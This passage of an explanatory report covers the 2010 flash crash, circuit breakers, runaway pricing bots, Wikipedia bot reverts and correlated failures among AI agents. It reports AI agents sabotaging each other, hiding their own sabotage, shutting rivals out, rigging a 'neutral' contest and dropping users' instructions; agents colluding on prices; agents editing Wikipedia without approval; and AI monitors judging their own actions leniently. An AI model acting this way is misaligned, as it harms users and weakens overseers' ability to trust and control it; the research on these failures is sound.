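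| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, at $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade for one cent |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the fall |

With so few buyers left, small sales moved the price sharply. In testimony to the US Senate, Duffy (2010) said that several traders sold 1,100 contracts and drove the index price down 12.75 points, about 1.2%, in roughly half a second. The whole order was 68 times that size.

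An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. Many investors leave stop orders, which turn into sales if the price falls to a chosen level, so one sale can set off the next. The exchange pauses trading if a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six points. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a single reopening price. The E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 and rose by more than 40 points in three minutes.

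The pause covered only that exchange, and some of the worst prices elsewhere came after it. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Many of these trades were ordinary investors' orders that arrived when there were almost no buyers. Accenture shares traded for a cent and were back at $39.51 within a minute.

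### Volume that looked like demand

The selling program had its own safeguard, a target of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, so it would sell slowly in a quiet market and faster in a busy one. That works if high volume means that many people want to buy, but volume also rises when the same contract changes hands many times without anyone wanting to keep it.

Suppose other people trade B contracts a minute among themselves, the program sells s, and each contract it sells changes hands m times within the minute, including the first sale. Total volume is B + ms. The program's sales settle at 9% of that:

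s = 0.09B / (1 − 0.09m)

If B is 10,000, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute when every buyer keeps what they bought, about 1,640 when each contract changes hands five times, and 9,000 when each changes hands ten times. If each contract changes hands more than about eleven times, sales keep rising, because each minute's selling creates enough volume to make the program sell more in the next.

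High-frequency traders supplied much of this volume. Their programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. In the 14 seconds before the pause, these traders traded about 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. At 9%, that volume could have allowed for up to 2,430 further sales.

The fast traders passed contracts on because they kept their own holdings small, which is a sensible way for a firm to avoid a large loss. In the published version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues found that fast traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days studied. Slower market makers, who also buy and sell all day, never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors wanted to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. Because the firms limited their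 holdings to protect themselves, most of that gap was left for other buyers to fill. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier.

This part involved very few traders. Kirilenko and colleagues classed 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts that used the market as high-frequency traders, and these 16 made about 29% of the day's volume. A flash crash therefore doesn't need many traders if they are fast and trade constantly with one another.

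The fast traders also did not have to behave unusually to do harm. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between their buying and recent price changes was the same during the crash as on the three days before it. A regulator who had tested one of these programs on a calm day would have seen the behaviour that later did harm, but would have had no sign that it was harmful.

In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up waiting orders to slower investors who trade on what they think shares are worth. This suggests monitoring that ratio rather than the number of traders. A market could grow tenfold without becoming more fragile if both groups grew at the same rate, but it could become dangerous if the slower investors left.

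### Who caused it?

The official report treats the 75,000-contract order as the trigger, in a market already short of buyers. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, replied that this seller made less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes and did more than half of its selling while prices were rising.

Both of CME's figures are compatible with the official account. According to the official report, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, leaving 40,000 to sell during the recovery. A program that bases its sales on the previous minute's volume also makes up a smaller share of trading when volume surges. If volume doubles in a minute, a target of 9% becomes 4.5% of current trading. CME had a market and a customer to defend, but its figures show that other traders did most of the selling near the bottom. The order may have contributed mainly by using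 up willing buyers before then.

Kirilenko and colleagues first concluded that fast traders didn't cause the crash but contributed to it. When few orders remain at the best price, a fast trader often takes the last of them and then trades at the next price. On a calm day, this makes the price change milliseconds sooner, but when most people are selling, it can deepen the fall. In the published version, they report how fast traders' holdings moved with prices, without claiming that one drove the other.

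Some traders normally buy in one market and sell in another, which spreads a large sale over both. *A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, also raises the possibility that these traders stopped that afternoon, so the seller had to rely on the buyers in one market alone. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence for this suggestive.

Five years after the crash, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel in order to mislead others about supply and demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program changed its orders more than 81,000 times on 6 May, but only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20–29% of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini. Sarao pleaded guilty to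 spoofing and wire fraud, and admitted contributing to the extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders that day.

That admission came in an agreed court order, not from an independent test of what moved prices, so it doesn't settle how much Sarao contributed to the crash. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40, just before the steep fall and five minutes before the low. It had usually kept them at least three or four price steps away from the best offer, and Aldrich and colleagues found little or no link between orders that far away and later prices. They thought it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, though they couldn't rule out that other programs had reacted to his orders.

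Investigators of the 2010 flash crash had the full record of orders, but they weren't looking for spoofing, according to James Moser, then the CFTC's acting chief economist (Treasury & Risk, *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished*, 2015). People can likewise miss a problem in a complete log of what AI agents did if they don't think to look for it.

Even the value of the five-second pause is open to dispute. CME credits it with bringing back buyers, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommended wider use of short pauses. But Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, were increasingly delayed. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feeds began to label those trades as late, and the recovery started almost at once. Traders may have come back because they could again tell old prices from new ones. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary,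 and the pause may have been necessary but not enough on its own.

### Circuit breakers and price bands

A circuit breaker is an automatic pause triggered when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. In June 2010, a month after the crash, the SEC approved a trial of breakers for single stocks. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes their replacement, known as limit up-limit down, which it approved on 31 May 2012. It puts a moving band around each stock's price:

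1. The band's centre is the stock's average price over the previous five minutes.
2. Trades may take place only within a set percentage of that average. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives this as 5% for the stocks in two large indexes and certain funds, and 10% for other securities, with both figures doubled around the opening and close.
3. If the price reaches the edge of the band and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

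With a 5% band, a stock that had averaged $40 couldn't trade below $38, so nobody could have sold Accenture for a cent. But the band moves with the price, so it limits only how fast a stock can fall. A stock that lost 4% every five minutes would be down 39% after an hour without ever reaching the bottom of the band.

At the same time, the SEC revised a second breaker, which stops trading across the whole market when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below its close on the previous trading day. According to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a fall of 7% or 13% stops all share trading for 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies after 3:25 pm. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

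### 24 August 2015

Heavy selling by worried investors at the opening on Monday 24 August 2015 severely tested both safeguards. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of them funds that trade like shares, and 220 were in other securities.

Such a fund holds a basket of shares, and traders normally keep its price close to the basket's value. If the fund is cheaper than its shares, they buy the fund and sell the shares. To do that safely, they have to know what the shares are worth. Suppose each share that isn't trading could be worth up to 10% less than its last price. If those shares make up 1% of the fund, the fund's value is uncertain by 0.1%, which a trader can ignore. If they make up 40%, it is uncertain by 4%, and the trader may decide to stay out.

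Many shares weren't trading on their home exchange that morning, although breakers were not the main reason. The New York Stock Exchange opens its stocks partly by hand on volatile days. By 9:35, five minutes after the official start, it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, according to an SEC research note summarized in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Traders pulled back, and the volume of orders near the best prices for exchange-traded products was more than 90% below normal. With so few orders, fund prices fell quickly and the funds' own breakers began to trip.

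The halts then spread to other products, because when trading in a fund stops, trading in options on that fund stops too. This removes another clue to the fund's value. One fund halted 11 times, according to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017). At five minutes per halt, the fund went at least 55 minutes without trading.

Price bands can also hold back a recovery, as Markets Media points out. Suppose a fund's shares are worth $100, but their price falls to $70 and a 10% band settles around that price. Nobody may then pay more than $77, so buyers who know the shares' real value can't move the price straight back to $100. They have to push it up in stages, and each stage can set off another halt.

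The breakers were only part of the problem. According to InvestmentNews, a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, although every stock listed on Nasdaq had opened on time. The SEC compared three funds that hold the same S&P 500 shares. Two followed the futures price fairly closely. The third, IVV, halted twice. Between the halts, the spread between its buying and selling prices was more than 250 times the average. Uncertainty about the shares affected all three funds, so it can't by itself explain the difference. IVV may have lost its buyers before the first halt, and the halt may then have kept them away.

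Most funds did not halt that morning. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that 302 of 1,569 funds (19.2%) did. In the SEC's smaller sample, only one of the 48 most heavily traded funds halted, compared with 66 of the 287 least traded. So the bands worked well for funds with many buyers, and worst for funds where a pause could bring few buyers back.

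The breaker for the whole market never tripped, because the published S&P 500 index fell by only 5.2%, short of the 7% limit. But for stocks that hadn't opened in New York, the index still used Friday's closing price. If half of an index has fallen by 10% and the other half hasn't opened, the index shows a fall of 5%. SPY fell by 7.8%, and the shares it held fell by about 8% when valued at current prices. The breaker therefore relied on an index that was least reliable when many stocks hadn't opened.

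A circuit breaker that halts one stock works for isolated trouble because most other stocks are still trading. When many breakers trip together, each halt makes it harder to price anything that depends on the halted stock. One remedy would be to count the halts and switch to a single, coordinated pause if too many happen at once.

### AI agents outside a market

AI agents are much slower than the trading programs of 2010, which could react in milliseconds, but they can still act faster than the people who supervise them. An agent that takes ten seconds per step could have reacted 27 times during the steep part of the crash, while a manager who checks once an hour would have missed all of it. A useful pause would also have to be longer for this agent. Five seconds was a long time for a trading program, but the agent couldn't finish a single step in that time.

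Agents built on language models can also reason about causes. The selling program of 2010 ignored price and time, but an agent with the same task could notice that prices were collapsing and stop to ask why. It might not be able to find out, because the E-mini market publishes prices and quantities without identifying the traders. An agent couldn't have distinguished 27,000 contracts bought by thousands of investors from 27,000 passed around by a few firms.

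Similar false signals can arise wherever agents judge something by how much others use it. Suppose a thousand agents choose a software package because it has many downloads, and each downloads it 50 times while testing its work. The package gains 50,000 downloads from a thousand decisions, which may all be based on the same earlier count. The website hosting the package could reduce the problem by counting the agents' separate owners instead of downloads.

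An agent that can question a signal won't necessarily do so. In AI Village, an empty file helped keep agents searching for a contact list that people had told them didn't exist.

Agents can also start a rush by trying to predict what other agents will do. Suppose a cloud outage leaves 100 companies needing ten spare servers each, and another provider has 1,200, enough for everybody. But if each company's agent expects the others to hoard and so reserves 20, the first 60 companies take every server and the other 40 get none. Each agent made a defensible choice for its owner, much as each fast trader did by keeping its holdings small.

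An exchange can stop this kind of reaction because every trade on it passes through its systems. Many places where agents work have no equivalent, and two companies' agents may affect each other through a website that neither company controls. These places usually have no closing time either. The US stock market closes every afternoon, which ends a mistake there and gives people the evening to investigate, while agents can keep reacting to each other all night.

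Price bands are also hard to copy because they require a number with a meaningful recent average. An operator could put a band around a price, a budget or a count of rented servers, for example by letting the count change by no more than 20% in five minutes. The text of a contract and the contents of a codebase have no such average.

Whoever runs a shared environment could still build a circuit breaker that compares the amount of activity with the net change it produces, the ratio that revealed the crash. If two assistants move the same meeting 40 times and it ends up where it started, the moves were pointless whatever each assistant's reasons. A code-hosting service could pause changes to a file when agents keep reversing each other's edits. The threshold would need testing, since programmers also undo a lot of work while looking for a bug.

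How a service restarts after a pause matters as much as the pause. If a thousand agents each save up one request a minute during a ten-minute pause and then send them all, the service gets 10,000 requests at once and may collapse. The futures exchange avoided this by letting traders revise their orders during the pause and then matching those orders in one auction. A code-hosting service could likewise let agents withdraw or update their waiting changes, then check for conflicts and apply the changes that don't conflict in order.

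Stopping can itself cause damage, as it did when Waymo's cars waited in traffic for an answer. If one service pauses, agents that depend on it may stall, or they may switch to another service and overload it, much as problems spread from shares to funds and options in 2015. Before adding a circuit breaker, an operator would need to know what depends on the service and whether the breaker's measurements would still work during a pause.

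Prices could also recover in 2010 because the companies behind the shares hadn't changed, and exchanges can cancel trades made at absurd prices. Agents' mistakes often can't be reversed. If two agents have each deleted one of the last two copies of a backup, a pause that begins a second later won't bring either copy back. Actions like that have to be checked beforehand, and the check has to account for what other agents are about to do.

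## What happened when software bots shared websites and shops?

Two pricing programs can drive a price to an absurd level, even if they act much more slowly than the trading programs that can crash a market in minutes. In April 2011, two sellers on Amazon each wanted more than $1.7 million for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 biology book, while 15 used copies on the same page started at $35.54. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen, a biologist whose lab wanted another copy, describes checking the page repeatedly and working out that both sellers were using pricing programs.

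Once a day, the seller profnath's program set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. At that rate, a price doubles about every three days and goes from $135 to over $23 million in 51 days. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed it down to $134.97.

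Both rules made sense. Profnath presumably wanted to offer the cheapest new copy. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy a copy elsewhere if a customer ordered one, so its price had to cover that cost. Against a competitor's fixed price of $100, profnath would have settled at $99.83 and bordeebook at $127.06. Prices kept rising only because each program reacted to the other and the two factors multiplied to more than 1. With bordeebook's rule in place, profnath would have had to undercut it by more than 21% to stop the rise.

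Neither program checked whether its price was plausible. If either seller had set a maximum of $500, the rise would have stopped there. A 30% limit on daily increases would have made no difference.

An agent built on a language model would probably notice that a textbook shouldn't cost millions, but its pricing could go wrong less visibly. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents had identical costs and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents that couldn't send messages still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but shops that compete hard can also end up with identical prices, and Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were. If agents did keep prices high this way, customers could overpay for a long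 time because no single price would look absurd.

### Automatic replies that answer each other

Email has a similar problem, and a few simple rules prevent most of it. Suppose two colleagues are both on holiday with automatic replies switched on. One message between their accounts sets off a reply, which sets off a reply to the reply. At one reply a second, the accounts would exchange 86,400 messages in a day. RFC 3834, an internet standard that Keith Moore wrote in 2004, recommends three precautions:

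- A program labels its automatic replies as automatic.
- It doesn't answer messages that carry such a label.
- An out-of-office program doesn't send the same reply to the same person again for several days, with seven days as the suggested default.

The label works only if one program adds it and the other checks for it, while the waiting period works even if the other program follows no rules. Software enforces both, so they protect a million accounts as well as they protect two. A thousand accounts that each answered all the others once a week would still send 999,000 replies a week, but those replies couldn't set off an endless exchange.

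AI agents can't use these rules unchanged. An out-of-office message can be ignored because it doesn't need an answer, but two agents negotiating a delivery date have to answer each other. A language model can also word every reply differently, so a program that looks only for repeated text would miss the loop. The program could instead count replies and pause a conversation after 20 automated messages until a person reviews it. With enough agents, people would have another queue of conversations to review.

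### Did Wikipedia's bots fight each other?

Wikipedia uses bots for repetitive work such as repairing links and removing vandalism. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) counted how often editors reverted each other on 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. To revert an edit is to undo it by restoring an earlier version of the page. Over those ten years, the average bot on the English edition reverted other bots 105 times, while the average person reverted other people 3 times. The average for bots was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese.

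Bots make far more edits than people, so these figures don't show that bots are more prone to conflict. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. They were surprised that helpful bots undid each other's work at all, sometimes for years. Taha Yasseri, one of the researchers, told the Oxford Internet Institute that these bots had the same goal and weren't competing, unlike the trading programs in a flash crash.

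The study also found more back-and-forth between bots in smaller language editions, where coordination should have been easier, possibly because bots were more active there and so met more often. If so, the problem depended more on how often bots met than on how many there were.

In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017), Geiger and Halfaker replied that a revert isn't necessarily a conflict. When somebody renames an article, bots point its old titles to the new one. If somebody later changes the name back, another bot points those titles back to the original name. This restores the earlier version and counts as a revert, although both bots did what people wanted. For the article on relations between Japan and the United States, the second bot's edit came seven months after the first. In March 2013, a single bot reverted 146,614 edits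 by other bots, with the community's approval, because a new central database had made the links those bots had added redundant.

Geiger and Halfaker found 561,936 reverts between bots in articles across seven language editions of Wikipedia up to 2016. The reverted bot never responded to 93.9% of them, and half came more than 62 days after the edit they undid. Nearly 96% were repairs to redirects or to links between language editions. They estimate that at most 4% were real conflicts, and more likely about 0.5%, or roughly 3,000 reverts in 16 years.

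Both researchers were long-standing Wikipedia volunteers who had worked for the foundation that hosts it. This helped them interpret the edits but may have made them sympathetic to Wikipedia's rules. They sorted most reverts by the descriptions that bots attach to their edits, which can be wrong. One faulty bot labelled its edits as rescuing a source while deleting part of the reference. However, the researchers also checked random samples by hand. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Tsvetkova and colleagues had also traced most of the reverts to bots that maintain links between languages, and believed the conflict had ended when the central database took over that work.

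Well-meant bots do sometimes get stuck undoing each other's work, which is the part of the original claim that still holds. From April 2010 to October 2012, one bot kept shortening certain links while another kept restoring the longer form, and people took over two years to notice. In July 2016, a bug made one bot damage references that another then repaired. The two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on one page. In another case, an administrator told one bot about a new category name but forgot to update the page that a second bot relied on, so the two moved the same articles back and forth until a developer stepped in. Wikipedians had already resolved every real conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found.

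Their data also show how hard it would be to build a circuit breaker that pauses agents when they keep reversing each other. Even when the same two bots repeatedly reverted each other on the same page, about 90% of the reverts that came within 180 days were routine. For example, one bot adds a notice when an administrator locks a page, and another removes it when the lock expires. A breaker that reacted to every repeat would mostly interrupt useful work. To avoid that, it would have to wait for many repeats in a short time, but then it would miss a slow conflict like the one over links.

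### Which of Wikipedia's rules need few bots?

Wikipedia's bot policy for the English edition combines several safeguards, and they would cope very differently with a thousand times as many bots.

| Rule | With a thousand times as many bots |
|---|---|
| Volunteers approve each task, usually after a supervised trial | Requests pile up or get less attention |
| Each bot has its own labelled account | Still works if operators are honest |
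| A named operator answers complaints and repairs damage | Fails if one person runs too many bots |
| A bot makes no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval | Total edits can still grow a thousandfold |
| A bot can slow down when servers lag | Still works if nearly every bot does it |
| Administrators block bots that break the rules | Somebody has to notice each one |

Approval is the safeguard that depends most on there being few bots. Suppose volunteers spend three hours on each request, including the trial. A hundred requests a year would take 300 hours, but 100,000 would take 300,000, a year's work for about 150 full-time staff. Geiger and Halfaker identified 6,522 current and former bot accounts across all language editions of Wikipedia. OpenAI ran more agents than that at once on a single mathematics problem. Because volunteers approve tasks rather than individual copies,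 a thousand copies doing one approved job might need only one decision, but that doesn't help if each agent chooses its own work.

The other rules depend on approval more than they appear to. Under the policy, bots with non-urgent tasks should work slowly enough for people to review their edits. At 20 edits a minute and ten seconds per check, it would take more than three people to keep up with one bot. Wikipedia's list of recent changes also hides edits by approved bots by default. People can leave most of these edits unchecked because somebody examined the bot beforehand.

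Having bots slow down when servers lag requires no reviewers, and it responds to the total load however many bots there are. In these respects it resembles the congestion control of the early internet more than anything else in the policy does. But the policy only suggests it, and it protects the servers, not the quality of the articles.

The policy also generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that need human judgement, including spelling corrections. People use AI agents largely for work that needs judgement, so Wikipedia's good record with simple bots is weak evidence that the same rules would work for agents that write articles.

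In March 2026, an AI agent with the account name TomWikiAssist wrote several Wikipedia articles and edited others, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. In a blog post quoted by Gizmodo, the agent wrote that it had been editing for weeks before an editor flagged it as an unapproved bot. Its owner had told it to edit Wikipedia, but it picked the articles itself. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent filed a conduct complaint against human editors. Blocking one agent can therefore create extra work for volunteers.

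Later that month, Wikipedia's editors tightened their rules on AI-written text. Editors may now use language models to suggest refinements to their own writing, but a person has to review the suggestions and the model may not add content of its own. Among editors who follow the rule, this limits AI-assisted text to what people have time to check.

Some operators don't follow the rules. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation found OpenAI's agents trying to edit Wikipedia without disclosure or approval, and that the agents may have contributed to disruptions of its sites. Approval, labels and named operators can't restrain an agent whose operator never declares it. Volunteers then have to identify it by its behaviour, which gets harder as more agents edit.

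### Three agents with conflicting instructions

Wikipedia's two link bots did nothing worse than repeat the same edits for two and a half years. AI agents behaved very differently in an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 and had designed after seeing similar behaviour in real use. In each run, three copies of the same model had instructions to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs with each model.

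Agents running on every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They went from replacing each other's work to sabotaging it and disguising their own, and in many runs one agent shut the others out of the machine. Unlike a simple bot, an agent can wonder why its work keeps disappearing, which makes the conflict worse if it concludes that somebody is attacking it. But the same ability lets it work out that the others have different instructions, which is how many of the conflicts ended.

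Anthropic counted a run as a truce if all three agents agreed to a resolution. With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

More capable models therefore seem better at ending such conflicts, but the 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some runs, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. On a live service, the damage could have happened by then. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action faster, and concludes that coordination doesn't emerge naturally from greater intelligence. The models differ in training as well as ability, so the experiment can't show whether training or ability made Mythos 5 better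 at reaching truces.

A truce may not give users what they asked for, either. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest, and the losers dropped their users' instructions. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. In other runs, the agents cleaned up and asked for a person to decide, which is better but requires somebody to be free to answer. At a thousand such conflicts a week, a 98% truce rate would leave 20 failures and 980 truces that somebody might need to check.

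Preventing the conflict would take less work than settling it. Wikipedia requires agreement on a task before a bot starts, and under that rule somebody would have had to choose one language first. A company could keep a similar register, where an agent claims a program before rewriting it and software refuses a second claim. Each claim needs only one check, however many agents there are. The register would still miss indirect conflicts, such as when two agents change different programs that rely on the same database.

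## What changes when many agents run on the same model?

In Anthropic's experiment, three copies of one model sabotaged each other because their instructions conflicted. Copies with matching instructions tend instead towards correlated failure, which means they fail together because they share a model, instructions or surroundings.

Safety estimates often leave this correlation out. A company that tests one agent at a time knows only each agent's failure rate, and assuming independence lets it multiply those rates. The assumption also works fairly well for hardware, where a spare part rarely wears out at the same moment as the original. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an early test of the assumption for software, run by Knight and Leveson in 1986. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities wrote their own versions of the same program without contact with each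 other. The versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than chance would predict, and copies of a language model have far more in common than those programmers did.

### Why more agents don't average the risk away

Let p be the chance that an agent fails on a given day, N the number of agents, and r the correlation between two agents' failures. If r is 0, one agent's failure says nothing about another's. If r is 1, they always fail together. The variance of the share of agents that fail is:

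p(1 − p)[1/N + (1 − 1/N)r]

The 1/N term comes from each agent's own bad luck, which averages out as N grows. The other term comes from pairs of agents and approaches r, so adding more agents doesn't remove it.

With 10,000 agents and a 1% daily failure rate, the average is 100 failures a day, however correlated the failures are. But the correlation greatly affects the standard deviation, which measures how far the daily count typically is from that average.

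| Correlation (r) | Average failures | Standard deviation | Independent agents whose failing share would vary as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | about 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 | about 315 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 100 | about 629 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 100 | about 832 | 1.4 |

The last column is the effective number of agents, N/(1 + (N − 1)r). It can't exceed 1/r, so when the correlation r is 0.1, even a million agents average out the risk no better than ten independent ones.

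The standard deviation doesn't show how bad the worst days are. Of the 10,000 agents, about 1,090 might fail on one day in eleven and none on the other days, or about 90 might fail on most days and all 10,000 on one day in a thousand. Both patterns have a 1% failure rate and a correlation of 0.1. A company with enough staff to handle 1,100 failures a day could handle the first pattern but not the second, so it needs to know both the correlation and which situations could make every copy fail.

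### Copies make the same choices

Anthropic's August 2026 experiments show how similarly copies of a model can behave when they start from the same point. When 30 agents on one model came online together to build a game, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the code) named "mvp-game-loop", though they could have chosen almost any name. In another test, agents had to create something impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects hit similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

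Anthropic also had agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone does badly if they all do it. The agents could talk to each other. They settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, because they'll have different backgrounds and won't all run on its model, Claude. But it still expects that when many agents face the same situation, they'll act much more alike than people would.

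In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared models with people by asking 301 people and 16 models to name a city, a colour and ten other kinds of thing. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others had to match an unseen partner's answer or give a different one. The table shows how often two answers were the same.

| Task | Two people | Two different models | Two copies of one model |
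|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 37% | 58% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 53% | 72% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 9% | 27% |

Copies of the same model are good at making the same choice, which is useful if agents need a common file format, but bad at making different choices, which is harmful if they need to spread out over many servers. This varies widely by model. When copies had to give different answers, those of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 11% of the time and those of Gemma3-27B did so 93% of the time. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average.

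Agents with tools can easily get around this problem by having ordinary software choose at random. With 100 servers, two agents would then pick the same one 1% of the time, whatever model they run on.

Similarity between agents can also keep prices high. In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight sellers matched prices, but the game did not show whether customers paid too much. Keppo, Li and colleagues measured how far agents' prices rose above the competitive level in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). Two similar agents that both aimed for long-term profit charged 22% above that level. The excess fell to 10% when one of them aimed only for short-term profit, and to 7% when one had less data on past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one reduced it only to 21%, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

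More sellers eventually helped customers. The excess fell from 36% with three sellers to 3% with five. In this case, a larger population was safer, and differences in goals and information helped more than a difference in model size.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using models from several developers may not fully avoid these problems, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models, measuring how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In a set of answers from 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models had picked wrong options at random. In a set from 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

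Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and designs differed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with another measure. This makes it harder to choose a checker, because the most capable candidates may also be the most likely to miss what the agent missed.

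Newer results also show models making similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) found that errors on the same test had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. They traced much of the similarity to preference training, in which developers train a model towards answers that raters prefer. In one large model, this step raised the correlation between copies' errors from 0.47 to 0.75, while also raising accuracy from 68% to 78%.

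These studies did not measure r for agents at work. Their models all answered the same questions, and some questions are hard for every model. The test that Begin and colleagues used is also built around common misconceptions, which many models may have learned from the same texts. Agents with unrelated tasks should fail together less often, unless something affects all of them.

### A better choice for each, a worse result for all

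Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out a field planted with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without an unexpected failure.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own staff's ranking of the candidates or a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire always gets the algorithm's second choice. If both use their own staff, the second firm gets its own first choice whenever the two rankings have different top candidates, and that person is better on average than a second choice. Under fairly mild conditions, there is always some algorithm that is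 more accurate than the staff and that each firm would choose, but that leaves both firms worse off than if neither had used it.

Two companies that scan the same open-source program for bugs might both choose a scanner that finds 60% of the bugs over one that finds 50%. Together they would still find only 60%, because both would miss the same bugs. Two different 50% scanners with independent misses would find 75%.

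Under the theorem, a shared algorithm can still be beneficial, since one that ranked candidates almost perfectly would do better than two sets of fallible staff. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. In a simulated job market by Kim and colleagues, employers that used language models did worst when they all used the same one. They did best when each used a recent model from one of several companies. Those models shared more errors than a random selection would have, but accuracy mattered more than diversity in that comparison.

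### Checkers, votes and monitors

Correlation between agents' errors matters most for safeguards that use one agent to catch another's mistakes. Suppose a worker and its checker each misread a fraction p = 1% of instructions, and their errors have correlation r. The chance that both misread the same instruction is p² + rp(1 − p). Out of 10,000 instructions, the worker misreads about 100. The checker misses about 1 of these if r is 0, about 11 if r is 0.1, and about 70 if r is 0.7. Testing either agent alone would show the same 1% error rate in all three cases.

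A checker that runs on the same model as the agents it checks can still work well, as the reviewer in Vaid's experiment did. Recognising cheating is a different task from avoiding it, so an agent that fails at one may succeed at the other.

How a company presents the work also affects how strictly the checker judges it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that AI monitors were more lenient towards actions presented as their own, especially incorrect code and harmful actions on a computer. A fresh copy of the model that isn't told who did the work may avoid some of this leniency.

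It is less clear whether models favour other models from their own family. Goel and colleagues had models judge answers without an answer key, and the judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. One Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate. But *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested whether AI reviewers could find errors planted in scientific papers, and its judges didn't favour reviewers from their own family enough to distort the results. Shared blind spots probably affect judges less when they check whether a review mentions a known error than when they judge answers without a key.

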